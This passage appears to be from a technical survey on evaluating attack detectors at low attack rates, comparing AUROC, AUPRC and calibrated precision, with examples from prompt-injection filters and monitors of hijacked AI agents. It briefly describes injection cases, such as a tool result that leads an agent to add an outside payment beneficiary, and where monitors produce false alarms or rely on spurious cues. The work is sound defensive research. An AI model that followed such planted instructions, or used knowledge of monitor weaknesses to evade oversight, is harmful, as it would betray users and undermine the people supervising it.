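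Individual random runs deviated much further from the average for AUROC than for F1 or MCC. The average upward deviation reached about 0.25, enough to give a useless detector an AUROC of 0.75. A test set with a single positive would produce the same deviation, because a random score is equally likely to rank that positive anywhere. The attack rate does not bias AUROC, but having very few attacks in the test set makes the metric unreliable.

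The random baselines matter when researchers compare results across benchmarks. Hermary and colleagues list test sets with anomaly shares from 0.19%, for a collection of time series, to 90%, for a common setup of the CIFAR-10 image collection. Random scores get an AUPRC of about 0.002 on the time series and about 0.90 on CIFAR-10. In MVTec, a set of industrial photographs, 73% of the test images contain a defect but only 3.3% of the pixels are defective, so the AUPRC baseline depends on whether a detector scores images or pixels. The AUROC baseline is 0.5 in all of these cases.

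### What has to stay the same

The cancellation assumes that only the proportions of attacked and benign inputs change, while the distribution of scores within each class (the class-conditional score distribution) stays the same.

*A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis* (Fawcett and Flach, 2005) discusses when this is reasonable. Webb and Ting had objected that a change in class proportions usually comes with a change in the cases. Their example was a golfer who plays only when free and the weather is pleasant. These circumstances determine the class, so if the golfer starts playing more often, they must have changed, and the error rates of a classifier that predicts play will probably change too.

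Fawcett and Flach accept this for cases where the features cause the class, but point out that the class often causes the features. An infection, for example, causes fever and coughing. During an epidemic more patients are infected, but unless the organism mutates, each infected patient shows much the same symptoms as before, so a test for the infection keeps its TPR and FPR. Attacks mostly fit this second pattern, because the attacker's decision to attack puts the perturbation into the input. If the same attackers send more of the same attacks, the ROC curve doesn't change.

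Each class can also contain groups that grow at different speeds. In Fawcett and Flach's example of mobile phone fraud, both fraudsters and legitimate customers fall into groups with different habits. If one group grows faster than the others, the mixture within its class changes, and the error rates can change with it. Attackers can cause such a change deliberately by switching to attacks that the detector scores low.

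The people who build a test set can break the assumption too. Copying each benign input once doubles the benign class in the eight-input example and leaves the AUROC at 25/30, or 0.833. Adding five very easy benign inputs instead, each with a score of 0.05, gives the attacked inputs 15 more wins and raises the AUROC to 27.5/30, or 0.917. The attack rate is the same in both enlarged sets, so the increase comes entirely from the easier inputs. Richardson and colleagues found the same with Paragraph when they added copies of its lowest-scoring negative. The AUROC rose, but the AUPRC didn't change because the copies ranked below every positive. They argue that some researchers who had reported that imbalance inflates AUROC had confused these two ways of adding negatives.

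### Imbalance in the training data

The cancellation applies when the detector is already trained and only the share of attacks in the test data changes. Changing the share of attacks in the training data produces a different detector, which may rank inputs differently.

Rebalancing the training data sometimes has little effect on AUROC. *RadSight* (2026), a paper on AI systems that interpret radiology images, describes a model trained with about 4.2 negatives for each positive. The model recognised 96.45% of negative cases but only 30.38% of positive ones. Training on equal numbers changed the average AUROC only from 79.69% to 79.04%. So the model trained on imbalanced data ranked cases about as well as the other one, even though it missed most positives at its threshold. The paper warns that this isn't mathematically guaranteed, since rebalancing can alter the ranking a model learns.

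Severe imbalance in the training data can damage the ranking itself. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) proves this for a family of scores in which good ranking requires the scores of the common class to be spread out. A constant score minimizes the training error on the common class, so any spread increases that error. Spread lowers the total error only if it reduces the error on the rare class by more. When the rare class makes up a small enough part of the training data, its contribution to the total error is too small to offset the increase. The trained model then gives the common class nearly constant scores, and its AUROC stays below what other scores in the family could reach.

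*On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports that neural networks trained on imbalanced data fit the common class before the rare one, which mostly harms their ability to recognise new examples of the rare class. The harm grew with the imbalance and the complexity of the data, and disappeared when the two classes did not overlap. Training a detector on few attacks may therefore lower its AUROC, even though a low attack rate in the test set does not.

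### Test sets enriched with attacks

A random sample of 10,000 inputs from traffic with a 0.1% attack rate would contain about ten attacks, and a TPR measured on ten attacks can only move in steps of 0.1. An evaluator can instead collect 5,000 attacks and 5,000 benign inputs, measure the TPR on the first group and the FPR on the second, and then calculate the results for any attack rate. The AUROC needs no conversion. For precision, the simplest formula uses odds:

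odds that an alarm is real = odds of attack × TPR / FPR

At threshold 1, the example detector has a TPR/FPR ratio of 5.3. On a balanced test set, the odds of attack are 1 to 1, so there are 5.3 real alarms for each false one. At a 0.1% attack rate, the odds are 1 to 999, so there are 188 false alarms for each real one. *Mind your prevalence!* gives a general method for this, which writes all four counts of the confusion matrix in terms of TPR, FPR, the share of positives and the size of the test set. Any measure based on those counts can then be recalculated for any chosen share of positives.

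Abbasi and colleagues used this conversion to study detectors of hijacked AI agents at attack rates from 1% to 10%. Their main benchmark contains 5,536 attacked sessions and 5,500 benign ones, not counting failed attacks, which they scored separately. They calculated the precision of 0.076 at a 2% attack rate, mentioned earlier, from the formula rather than measuring it on a test set with 2% attacks. It corresponds to 12.2 false alarms for each correct alarm and a TPR/FPR ratio of about 4. On equal numbers of attacked and benign sessions, the same detector at the same threshold would have a precision of about 0.80. Converting the rates also lets the evaluator use every attack at every assumed rate, whereas removing attacks to reach 2% would discard most of them.

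The conversion corrects the proportion of attacks to benign sessions, but not the kinds of sessions in each class. Some of the benchmark's benign sessions were hard negatives, harmless cases that a detector can easily mistake for attacks. Changing only the share of hard negatives among the benign sessions moved the precision at a 2% attack rate between 0.039 and 0.117. An evaluator can add as many attacks as needed, but the test set's benign sessions still have to resemble the benign traffic in use.

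Readers can convert published results to a different attack rate if the evaluation gives enough detail. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) tests detectors of adversarial images on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, with a threshold set to give an FPR of 2% on separate clean images. It reports precision, recall and F1. If the FPR is also 2% on the test images, a detector that catches every attack has a precision of 0.98 on this balanced test set, but would have a precision of 0.048 at a 0.1% attack rate.

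An F1 alone does not allow this. The example detector has an F1 of 0.841 on a balanced test set, with a TPR of 0.841 and an FPR of 0.159. A second detector with a TPR of 0.75 and an FPR of 0.033 would have the same F1. At a 0.1% attack rate, the first detector's F1 would be 0.010 and the second's 0.043. An evaluation on an enriched test set therefore needs to report the TPR and FPR at the chosen threshold, or the precision, recall and share of attacks in the test set, so that readers can calculate the FPR.

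## AUROC or the precision-recall area

The precision-recall (PR) curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. Many researchers recommend the area under it, AUPRC, over AUROC when positives are rare. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that make this recommendation. Of these, 167 cite no source for it, and another 135 cite only works that do not make the recommendation. The source cited most often, 144 times, is *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006).

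### The origin of the advice

Davis and Goadrich wrote that ROC curves can look "overly optimistic" when one class greatly outnumbers the other. With many negatives, a large change in the number of false positives barely changes the FPR, but it changes precision a lot because precision compares false positives with true positives. In the example of a million inputs with a thousand attacks, a threshold of 3 gives 159 correct alarms and about 1,350 false ones. Another 1,000 false alarms would cut precision from 10.5% to 6.3%, but would raise the FPR only from 0.135% to 0.235%, which is almost invisible on a ROC plot.

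Davis and Goadrich make the remark about optimism in their introduction, and most of their paper is about how the two plots are related. On a given test set, every point on a ROC curve with a recall above zero corresponds to exactly one point on the PR curve. They also proved that if one detector's ROC curve is nowhere below another's, the same is true of their PR curves, and vice versa. AUROC and AUPRC can therefore rank two detectors in opposite orders only if the ROC curves cross. As McDermott and colleagues point out, Davis and Goadrich argued that the PR curve can be more informative, but they did not argue that the area under it is the better measure.

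In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) ran simulations that later papers often cite. They drew scores for 1,000 positives and either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives, and repeated this 1,000 times for classifiers of different quality. The ROC curves were the same at both ratios. At one point on the curve of a mediocre classifier, 500 true positives came with 160 false positives on the balanced data (about 76% precision) and 1,600 on the imbalanced data (about 24%). Only the PR plot showed this difference.

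This result follows from the cancellation explained earlier. As Richardson and colleagues point out, a reader needs only the class ratio to calculate precision from the ROC curve. Another of Saito and Rehmsmeier's simulations is harder to answer, because it compares two classifiers on the same data.

### The top of the list

Both classifiers in that comparison have an AUROC of 0.8. The one with good early retrieval spreads positives evenly over scores from 0 to 1 and gives most negatives low scores. The one with poor early retrieval spreads negatives evenly and gives most positives high scores. The false alarms at any recall follow from the score distributions, here with 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives:

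| Positives caught | False alarms, good early retrieval | False alarms, poor early retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 260 |
| 500 | 625 | 1,591 |
| 950 | 8,145 | 5,271 |

If an analyst could investigate only about a hundred alarms, nearly all of them would be real positives with the classifier that has good early retrieval, and most would be false with the one that has poor early retrieval. AUROC does not separate the two classifiers, because the first one's disadvantage further down the list offsets its advantage at the top. AUPRC is higher for the classifier with good early retrieval at both class ratios.

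AUROC can even be higher for the detector that an analyst would reject. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, in which curve I has an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514, while curve II has an AUROC of 0.875 and an AUPRC of 0.038. Two simple rankings reproduce these figures almost exactly. For curve I, ten attacks outscore every benign input and the other ten lie evenly spaced among the top 1,500 benign inputs. For curve II, all 20 attacks lie evenly spaced among the top 500 benign inputs. The first ten alarms are all real with curve I and would probably all be false with curve II. But an operator who must catch every attack has to accept about 1,500 false alarms with curve I and only 500 with curve II, so the detector with the higher AUROC is better for that purpose.

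Saito and Rehmsmeier found similar reversals when they tested five existing programs that search for microRNA genes. One test set had 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates, so random scores would have an AUPRC of about 0.008. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, but an AUPRC of 0.054. MiRFinder had the highest AUPRC, 0.106, despite an AUROC of 0.772, because it did better among the candidates it ranked highest.

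Researchers still make the argument in much the same form. In *Learning Discriminative and Generalizable Anomaly Detector for Dynamic Graph with Limited Supervision*, Tian, Qi and colleagues (2026) look for abnormal interactions in networks that change over time. They cite Davis and Goadrich for the view that AUROC is too optimistic under heavy imbalance, so they also report average precision and F1. On three datasets with artificial anomalies, their method had an AUROC of about 99.9% but an average precision of about 29%. These figures are compatible because an AUROC of 99.88% means that, on average, 0.12% of normal interactions outrank an anomaly. Among a million normal interactions, that is 1,200, which may be more than the number of anomalies.

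In their results on interactions from Wikipedia, an existing model called DyGFormer had a higher AUROC than another, TCL (85.6% against 77.7%), but a lower average precision (2.6% against 5.4%). A reader who saw only the AUROCs would choose DyGFormer, although TCL put more anomalies near the top of its ranking.

### How each area weights a false alarm

McDermott and colleagues reject the general claim that AUPRC is better for imbalanced data. Their first theorem pairs the earlier formula for AUROC with one for AUPRC. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen attack, q(t) the share of all inputs that score above t, and π the attack rate. With E for the average over attacks,

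AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × E[FPR(t) / q(t)]

AUROC gives equal weight to the false positive rate at every threshold t set at an attack's score. AUPRC divides that rate by q(t), the share of inputs that score above t, so a given false positive rate lowers AUPRC more when few inputs score above t. The division comes from the definition of precision, because the share of alarms that are false is (1 − π) × FPR / q(t), where π is the share of inputs that are attacks.

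Correcting any mistake (a benign input immediately above an attack) raises AUROC by the same amount, but their second theorem shows that it raises AUPRC more when the mistake is at a higher score. Suppose ten inputs are ranked from the highest score to the lowest, with attacks in places 2, 4 and 8. The precision with the threshold at each attack is 1/2, 2/4 and 3/8, so the average precision is about 0.46. The attack has the higher score in 13 of the 21 pairs of an attack and a benign input, so AUROC is about 0.62.

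| Ranking | Places of the attacks | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 4, 8 | 0.619 | 0.458 |
| After swapping places 1 and 2 | 1, 4, 8 | 0.667 | 0.625 |
| After swapping places 7 and 8 | 2, 4, 7 | 0.667 | 0.476 |

Each swap puts one more pair in the correct order, so the AUROC is 14/21 either way. The swap at the top raises the precision at one attack from 1/2 to 1, while the swap lower down raises the precision at another only from 3/8 to 3/7. The swap at the top therefore increases average precision about nine times as much.

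In general, moving an attack up one place, past a benign input, raises average precision by the precision at that attack divided by the number of inputs above it and by the number of attacks. This formula shows that the theorem has exceptions. Suppose the order is four benign inputs, four attacks, one benign input and a final attack. Moving the final attack up one place raises its precision from 5/10 to 5/9, which is slightly more than the rise from 1/5 to 1/4 when the highest attack moves up one place. Such exceptions require many attacks close together below a run of benign inputs, which is unusual when attacks are rare and the detector is reasonably good. In the example of a million inputs, moving an attack from 101st place to 100th raises average precision over a million times as much as moving one from 600,001st to 600,000th.

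McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on which mistakes matter most in use, not on class imbalance. This is good advice, but imbalance does affect how strongly AUPRC concentrates on the top of the list. Suppose one attack outscores 90% of the other attacks and a second outscores only 10%. For the example detector on a balanced test set, AUPRC gives the false positive rate at the first attack's score about 11 times as much weight as the rate at the second's. At an attack rate of 0.1%, it gives about 385 times as much.

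They also reply to the complaint that AUROC values look too high. They argue that when researchers compare models, what matters is whether the measure increases for the right improvements, not how high the numbers are. That answers the complaint for model comparison, but it doesn't help a buyer who reads an AUROC of 0.92 as a sign that most alarms will be real.

### Common and rare kinds of attack

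Because AUPRC gives extra weight to high scores, it can favor corrections within groups that have a larger share of positives. In their third theorem, McDermott and colleagues consider two groups and assume that scores are perfectly calibrated in the group with the smaller share. As that share approaches zero, the single correction that raises AUPRC most becomes almost certain to be between two members of the other group.

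They tested this with two simulated groups, one with 5% positive cases and the other with 1%, starting from an AUROC of about 0.85. At each step, they corrected whichever mistake raised the chosen measure most. When that measure was AUPRC, the group with 5% positives improved much more than the other, whereas with AUROC both groups improved about equally. In a more realistic version, each step made 15 small random reshuffles of the ranking and kept the one that scored best on the chosen measure. Choosing by AUPRC lowered the AUROC within the group with 1% positives.

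The evidence from real data is weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained models on four datasets common in fairness research and compared groups by sex and by race. The results were mixed where the groups had similar shares of positives, but AUPRC increasingly favoured the group with more positives as the difference in shares grew, with a rank correlation of 0.905 over the eight comparisons.

For an attack detector, the groups could be the channels through which inputs arrive. Suppose an assistant reads emails, of which one in a hundred carries a planted instruction, and calendar invitations, of which one in 100,000 does. Almost all calibrated scores for invitations will be very low, so most of the mistakes among invitations will occur at low scores. A developer who picks the version with the highest AUPRC will tend to favor improvements on emails, even if attacks through invitations do more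 damage.

The theorem does not directly cover two kinds of attack in the same stream of emails, because each group in the theorem has its own benign inputs. A similar effect is still likely if the detector learned from few examples of the rarer kind and gives it lower scores. Improving the ranking of attacks that already score high would then increase AUPRC the most.

AUROC does not solve this problem either. It counts every attack equally, so a kind of attack that makes up 1% of the total gets 1% of the weight. If the detector has an AUROC of 0.95 on the other 99% and ranks the rare kind at random, the overall AUROC is still 0.9455. An evaluator who cares about rare kinds of attack needs a separate AUROC for each.

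### One AUROC, many possible AUPRCs

*Interplay of ROC and Precision-Recall AUCs* (Mihelich, Castagnos and Dognin, 2024) gives a formula for the highest and lowest AUPRC that a detector with a given AUROC can have. These limits depend on the attack rate. For the example detector's AUROC of 0.921, one can find them by varying the FPR at each level of recall while keeping its average at 0.079.

AUPRC is highest if 92.1% of the attacks outscore every benign input and the remaining 7.9% score below all of them. This gives

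highest AUPRC = 1 + [(1 − π) / π] × ln(1 − π × (1 − AUROC))

which is 0.921 at an attack rate of 0.1%. AUPRC is lowest if benign inputs fill the very top of the list and the attacks come slightly below them. Catching half of the attacks then requires an FPR of about 8.3%, and catching all of them requires about 11.8%. The average FPR is still 0.079, but almost every alarm is false at every threshold, and the AUPRC is only 0.006.

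| | Attack rate 50% | Attack rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible AUPRC | 0.79 | 0.006 |
| AUPRC of the example detector | 0.92 | 0.062 |
| Highest possible AUPRC | 0.96 | 0.92 |

A high AUROC nearly guarantees a high AUPRC on balanced data, but it guarantees very little about AUPRC when attacks are rare. Mihelich and colleagues conclude that AUPRC is sometimes the more informative measure for imbalanced data. They also derive limits on AUROC for a given AUPRC. At an attack rate of 0.1%, an AUPRC of 0.062 is compatible with any AUROC from about 0.06 to 0.99, so a low AUPRC is an equally poor guide to how a detector ranks attacks in general.

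### Comparing AUPRC across test sets

The AUPRC of random scores equals the attack rate, as in the benchmarks mentioned earlier. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, proved that even the worst possible ranking has an AUPRC above zero. If every benign input outscores every attack, precision is still positive once the threshold reaches the attacks, and the area is

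lowest AUPRC of any ranking = 1 + (1 − π) × ln(1 − π) / π

The lowest possible area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is 0.005 when 1% of inputs are positive and 0.31 when half are. In one set of prediction tasks about films, an AUPRC of 0.4 was worse than guessing on a task with about 50% positives and fairly good on a task with about 5%.

One might correct for this by subtracting the random baseline or dividing by it. The next table shows four corrections applied to the example detector. The detector's scores within each class are the same in every column, so a successful correction would give the same number across the row.

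| Measure | 50% attack rate | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUPRC | 0.922 | 0.665 | 0.269 | 0.062 |
| AUPRC minus the baseline | 0.422 | 0.565 | 0.259 | 0.061 |
| AUPRC divided by the baseline | 1.8 | 6.7 | 26.9 | 61.8 |
| Rescaled so that guessing is 0 and perfect is 1 | 0.844 | 0.628 | 0.262 | 0.061 |
| Rescaled so that the worst ranking is 0 and perfect is 1 | 0.887 | 0.647 | 0.265 | 0.061 |

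None of the corrections works, because the attack rate affects precision differently at each threshold. At a threshold of 5, almost no benign input raises an alarm, so reducing the attack rate from 50% to 0.1% lowers precision only from nearly 1 to 0.82. At a threshold of 0, the same reduction divides precision by about 340. AUPRC averages over all these thresholds, so no single number can undo the separate effects. In simulations, Richardson and colleagues also found that subtracting the baseline, dividing by it or rescaling with it failed, because these effects depend on the shape of each detector's curve.

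Boyd and colleagues proposed the correction in the last row of the table and acknowledged that it only reduces the dependence. They trained a model on equal numbers of positives and negatives. Its AUPRC was 0.851 on a balanced test set and 0.330 on the original test set, which had 24 negatives per positive. After the correction, the values were 0.785 and 0.316.

Published AUPRC values can also differ because of the software used to compute them. Davis and Goadrich showed that joining distant points on a PR curve with straight lines overestimates the area, because precision does not change linearly between them. Their example has a single measured point, with a precision of 1 at a recall of 2%, in a dataset with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives. Straight lines give an AUPRC of 0.50, while the correct curve gives 0.031.

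### Recalculating precision at a chosen attack rate

The correction does work if the evaluator applies it to precision at every threshold, before computing the area. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, choose a reference rate π₀ and define

calibrated precision = TP / (TP + w × FP), where w = π(1 − π₀) / [π₀(1 − π)]

Here π is the attack rate in the test set. The factor w gives false positives the weight they would have relative to true positives if the attack rate were π₀. Dividing through by the class sizes gives the earlier formula for precision with π₀ in place of π. The area under the curve of calibrated precision against recall, also called calibrated average precision, therefore does not depend on the test set's attack rate, as long as the score distribution within each class stays the same. "Calibrated" here does not mean that scores match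 observed frequencies.

For a test set of 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign inputs and a reference rate of 0.1%, w is 999. At a threshold of 1, the example detector has 841 true positives and 159 false positives, so the calibrated precision is 841 / (841 + 999 × 159), or about 0.005, which matches the precision in the original stream of a million inputs. Repeating the calculation at every threshold gives the area of 0.062 in the last column of the table, without requiring a test set in which attacks are rare.

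Siblini and colleagues checked the formula on credit card transactions, of which about 0.17% were fraudulent. The older method was to discard random negatives until the test set had the desired ratio, compute the ordinary AUPRC, and average over many repetitions. The formula gave nearly the same values with a single calculation as the older method did with 1,000 repetitions. But if the test set has only 1,000 benign inputs, the formula counts each false alarm as 999, so the result can depend heavily on a few benign inputs with high scores.

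The reference rate also affects which detector ranks higher. Suppose detector A scores 20% of attacks above every benign input and spreads the rest evenly over the whole range of benign scores. Detector B spreads all attacks evenly among the top quarter of benign inputs, as in curve II earlier.

| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.875 |
| AUPRC at a 50% attack rate | 0.67 | 0.80 |
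| AUPRC at a 0.1% attack rate | 0.20 | 0.004 |

On a balanced test set, detector B has the higher AUROC and AUPRC. If attacks are rare, only detector A produces alarms worth an analyst's time. Evaluators who add AUPRC because attacks are rare can therefore still choose the wrong detector if they compute it on equal numbers of attacked and benign inputs. Siblini and colleagues saw a related effect on four datasets with less than 1% positives. With a reference rate of 50%, the model ranking by calibrated AUPRC was closer to the ranking by AUROC than to the ranking by ordinary AUPRC.

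They advise setting the reference rate according to the purpose. For monitoring a system over time, it can be the average rate in past data. For a detector not yet in use, it can be the lowest rate the operator expects, so that the area shows the worst case. When the attack rate is unknown, reporting the area at several reference rates is more honest than choosing one.

### Which question each measure answers

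AUROC measures ranking over all inputs, so it suits comparisons between detectors when nobody yet knows the attack rate, the threshold or how harmful each error is. McDermott and colleagues recommend it for that purpose. They also recommend it when missed positives do great harm, as in early cancer screening, because the operator will then use a low threshold and mistakes at high scores matter little. For rare attacks, this reasoning applies only if someone can handle the resulting alarms. In the example, a threshold low enough to catch 97.7% of attacks raises half a million false alarms.

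AUPRC averages precision over the thresholds that catch each attack in turn, at one attack rate. It suits an analyst who works down a list from the highest score and can check only part of it. McDermott and colleagues also recommend it when false positives are much worse than missed positives and fairness between groups is not a concern. Test sets rarely have the attack rate of real traffic, so the useful version for attack detection is usually calibrated AUPRC, reported with its reference rate.

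An evaluation can focus on high scores and still use the ROC curve. Richardson and colleagues separated classifiers with good and poor early retrieval with partial AUROC, the area over low false positive rates only. Partial AUROC does not change with the attack rate. The full AUROC and AUPRC both average over thresholds that an operator will never use. At the threshold the operator chooses, two detectors with the same AUROC or the same AUPRC can differ greatly in how many of their alarms are real.

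## How many alarms are false when attacks are rare

Precision, the chance that an alarm is real, is the most useful number for someone who has to respond to alarms. When attacks are rare, precision is low unless the detector raises very few false alarms.

### From error rates to precision

The earlier formula for precision follows from Bayes' rule. A share π of all inputs carries an attack, and the detector raises an alarm on a share TPR of them, so real alarms make up π × TPR of all inputs. By the same reasoning, false alarms make up (1 − π) × FPR. Precision is the first quantity divided by the sum of both:

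precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

In the example of a million inputs with a thousand attacks, a threshold of about 2.33 gives an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 37.2%. The detector catches 372 attacks and raises 9,990 false alarms, so its precision is 3.6%. On a test set with equal numbers of attacked and benign inputs, the same threshold gives a precision of 97%, even though the ROC curve is the same.

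Solving the formula for the FPR gives the largest false positive rate that still allows a wanted precision p:

largest FPR = TPR × [π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − p) / p]

If at least half of the alarms must be real, the last factor is 1. With an attack rate of 0.1% and a TPR of 0.8, the FPR can then be at most 0.8/999, or about 0.08%. The next table shows the limit for other attack rates at the same TPR.

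| Attack rate | Largest FPR for 10% precision | For 50% | For 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.3% | 0.81% | 0.090% |
| 0.1% | 0.72% | 0.080% | 0.0089% |
| 0.01% | 0.072% | 0.0080% | 0.00089% |

At a TPR of 0.8, the example detector has an FPR of 12.3%, about 150 times the highest FPR that would allow 50% precision at a 0.1% attack rate. It reaches that precision only with a threshold near 4.18, where it catches about 15 of the thousand attacks and raises about 15 false alarms.

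When attacks become ten times rarer, the FPR has to fall about tenfold to keep the same precision. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly intervenes in 1% of benign interactions. Its precision is 47.6% at an attack rate of 1% and 8.3% at 0.1%. At the lower attack rate, cutting wrong interventions to 0.1% of benign interactions brings the precision back to 47.4%.

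Catching more attacks raises precision much less than lowering the FPR does. If the example detector caught all thousand attacks at an FPR of 1%, its precision would rise from 3.6% to only 9.1%. If it still caught 372 attacks but had an FPR of 0.1%, its precision would be 27%.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this reasoning to systems that search computer logs for signs of a break-in. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of judging such a probability without considering how rare the event is. Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen workstations and one security officer who has other duties. Its computers write a million audit records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so 20 records in a million are signs of an intrusion, an attack rate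 of 0.002%.

If the detector catches every intrusion and has an FPR of 1 in 100,000, its precision is about 66%, so a third of its alarms are false. With a more realistic TPR of 0.7, the precision is 58%. Axelsson treats ten records as one event, which makes 100,000 events a day, so an FPR of 1 in 100,000 produces about one false alarm a day, compared with two real intrusions. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, there are about a hundred false alarms a day and the precision is about 2%, even if the detector catches every intrusion.

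Axelsson doubted that a security officer would keep investigating such alarms. The 2000 journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, cites studies of people who supervise power stations, paper mills and large ships. These studies suggest that most operators have lost faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms are false. Axelsson also mentions old advice that burglars should break in during working hours, when staff are used to false alarms.

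In the journal version, Axelsson also compares published detectors against a target TPR of 0.7 at an FPR of 1 in 100,000. Several had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. A few came close to the target, including the best detector in a large evaluation by DARPA, the US defence research agency. However, Axelsson suspected that the background traffic in that evaluation varied too little to expose false alarms.

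Axelsson called the assumed frequencies subjective, but a recent measurement shows that the numbers can be this extreme. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injections. The phrases turned up on 20,350 pages, and manual review confirmed injections on 9,676 of them. The search had an FPR of about 9 in a million, slightly lower than Axelsson's 1 in 100,000, but more than half of the pages it found were false alarms. These were typically tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection. The true attack rate remains unknown because the search could not find injections that used none of these phrases.

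The figures also depend on what counts as one input, as Axelsson acknowledged. An AI agent may call several tools during a task, and a filter can score each tool's output separately. *Passing the Test You Trained On* replayed the correct tool calls for 97 attack-free tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. One detector raised false alarms on 3.5% of the tool outputs but in 12.4% of the tasks, and a single alarm is enough to stop a task. The FPR and the attack rate in the formula must therefore both be per tool output or both be per task.

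### Detectors of hijacked AI agents

In October 2026, Abbasi and colleagues examined how this problem affects detectors that score the record of an agent's finished session. They first audited the eleven evaluations mentioned earlier, whose mixed test sets contained 16% to 86% attacks or other anomalies. Only four reported any threshold-free measure, such as AUROC. Six did not test on data from a second benchmark or source, and the other five tested on such data only in part. The audit was not a systematic review, and Abbasi and colleagues say they may have missed relevant work.

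For their own tests, they used a benchmark that Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) describe in *AgentDrift*. It consists of 12,536 synthetic sessions, all written by a language model, in which agents handle email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records. The main test set had 831 hijacked sessions and 825 benign ones.

Abbasi and colleagues set each trained detector's threshold at a score that 80% of the hijacked training sessions reached. They then measured the TPR and FPR on the test set and calculated precision from them as described earlier. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta. It uses a language model to check after each step whether the agent's latest action serves a goal that the user did not set, and a single positive result raises an alarm.

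| Detector | Information it uses | AUROC | TPR | FPR | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural regression | Ten features, such as session length | 0.830 | 0.795 | 0.284 | 0.054 |
| Combined regression | The same features and how often each tool was called | 0.879 | 0.771 | 0.192 | 0.076 |
| Recurrent network | The same features and the order of the tool calls | 0.936 | 0.682 | 0.045 | 0.238 |
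| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | The user's request and the agent's actions | 0.856 | 0.847 | 0.221 | 0.073 |
| Text classifier | All the text in the session | 0.999 | 0.763 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

Among 1,000 sessions with 20 hijacks, the combined regression would catch about 15 and raise about 188 false alarms. Its FPR would have to be 1.6%, a twelfth of the actual value, for half of its alarms to be real. If 0.1% of sessions were hijacked, its precision would be 0.4%.

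The recurrent network's AUROC is only 0.057 higher, but its precision is three times as high. Part of the difference in precision comes from its threshold, which was stricter on the test data than intended and lowered the TPR to 68%.

The text classifier raised no false alarms on 825 benign sessions, but a sample of that size cannot rule out an FPR of 0.4%, which would reduce its precision to about 0.77. More seriously, the classifier could tell the classes apart without recognising a hijack, because the language model that wrote the sessions used different stock wording for each category. The number "2026", for instance, appears in 74% of the ordinary benign training sessions but in fewer than 5% of the hijacked ones.

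### Hard negatives

AgentDrift includes 1,500 hard negatives, which are benign sessions that resemble attacks. In one, a user asks an agent to summarise an email thread and send the summary to colleagues. One email in the thread contains a request to forward a document to an audit address, and the agent's summary mentions a $5,000 payment to a supplier. Both details are typical of attacks, but the audit address and all the recipients belong to the user's company, and the agent does only what the user asked.

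In one of the real attacks, a bank customer asks about loan fees, and the fee lookup returns an invented policy that requires sending sensitive information to an outside address. The agent then adds this contact as a payment beneficiary. A detector has to compare the agent's actions with the user's request and contacts to tell the two sessions apart. Pinjari and Saint-Germain report that hard negatives fooled even the language model they used to check their dataset.

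Abbasi and colleagues' combined regression raised an alarm on 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. If h is the share of hard negatives among benign sessions, the overall rate is

FPR = (1 − h) × 0.118 + h × 0.387

Hard negatives made up 27% of the benign test sessions, which gives the FPR of 0.192. Setting h to 0 gives a precision of 0.117, and setting it to 1 gives 0.039, the two extremes mentioned earlier. With the original mix, the attack rate would have to vary from about 1.0% to 3.2% to produce the same range. Even an operator who knew the exact attack rate could therefore misjudge the precision by a factor of two or three.

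Failed attacks, in which the agent reads a planted instruction but does not follow it, complicate the count further. The combined regression raised an alarm on 21.8% of these sessions. An analyst looking for damage would call these alarms false, but someone looking for planted instructions to remove might welcome them. Pinjari and Saint-Germain count failed attacks as negatives by default, while Abbasi and colleagues score them separately. Both recommend reporting the false positive rate for each kind of negative.

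Filters for single prompts have the same weakness. Shire and Kim trained a detector that ranked injections above benign prompts almost perfectly. At the chosen threshold, its precision was 0.893 with nine benign prompts per injection, but 0.070 with 999. It raised a false alarm on about 1.2% of benign prompts in the ordinary test set, but on 31% of benign prompts from public collections that were about security-related topics. If such prompts made up 5% of benign traffic and the rest resembled the ordinary test set, the false positive rate would more than double and the precision of 0.070 would roughly halve.

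Training on hard negatives only partly solved this problem. Shire and Kim added 419 specially written hard negatives to the training data, and the false positive rate on similar test prompts dropped from 48.1% to 0.1%. On prompts from public collections, it only dropped from 31.4% to 31.0%. Adding examples from the same public sources might work better, but they did not test this.

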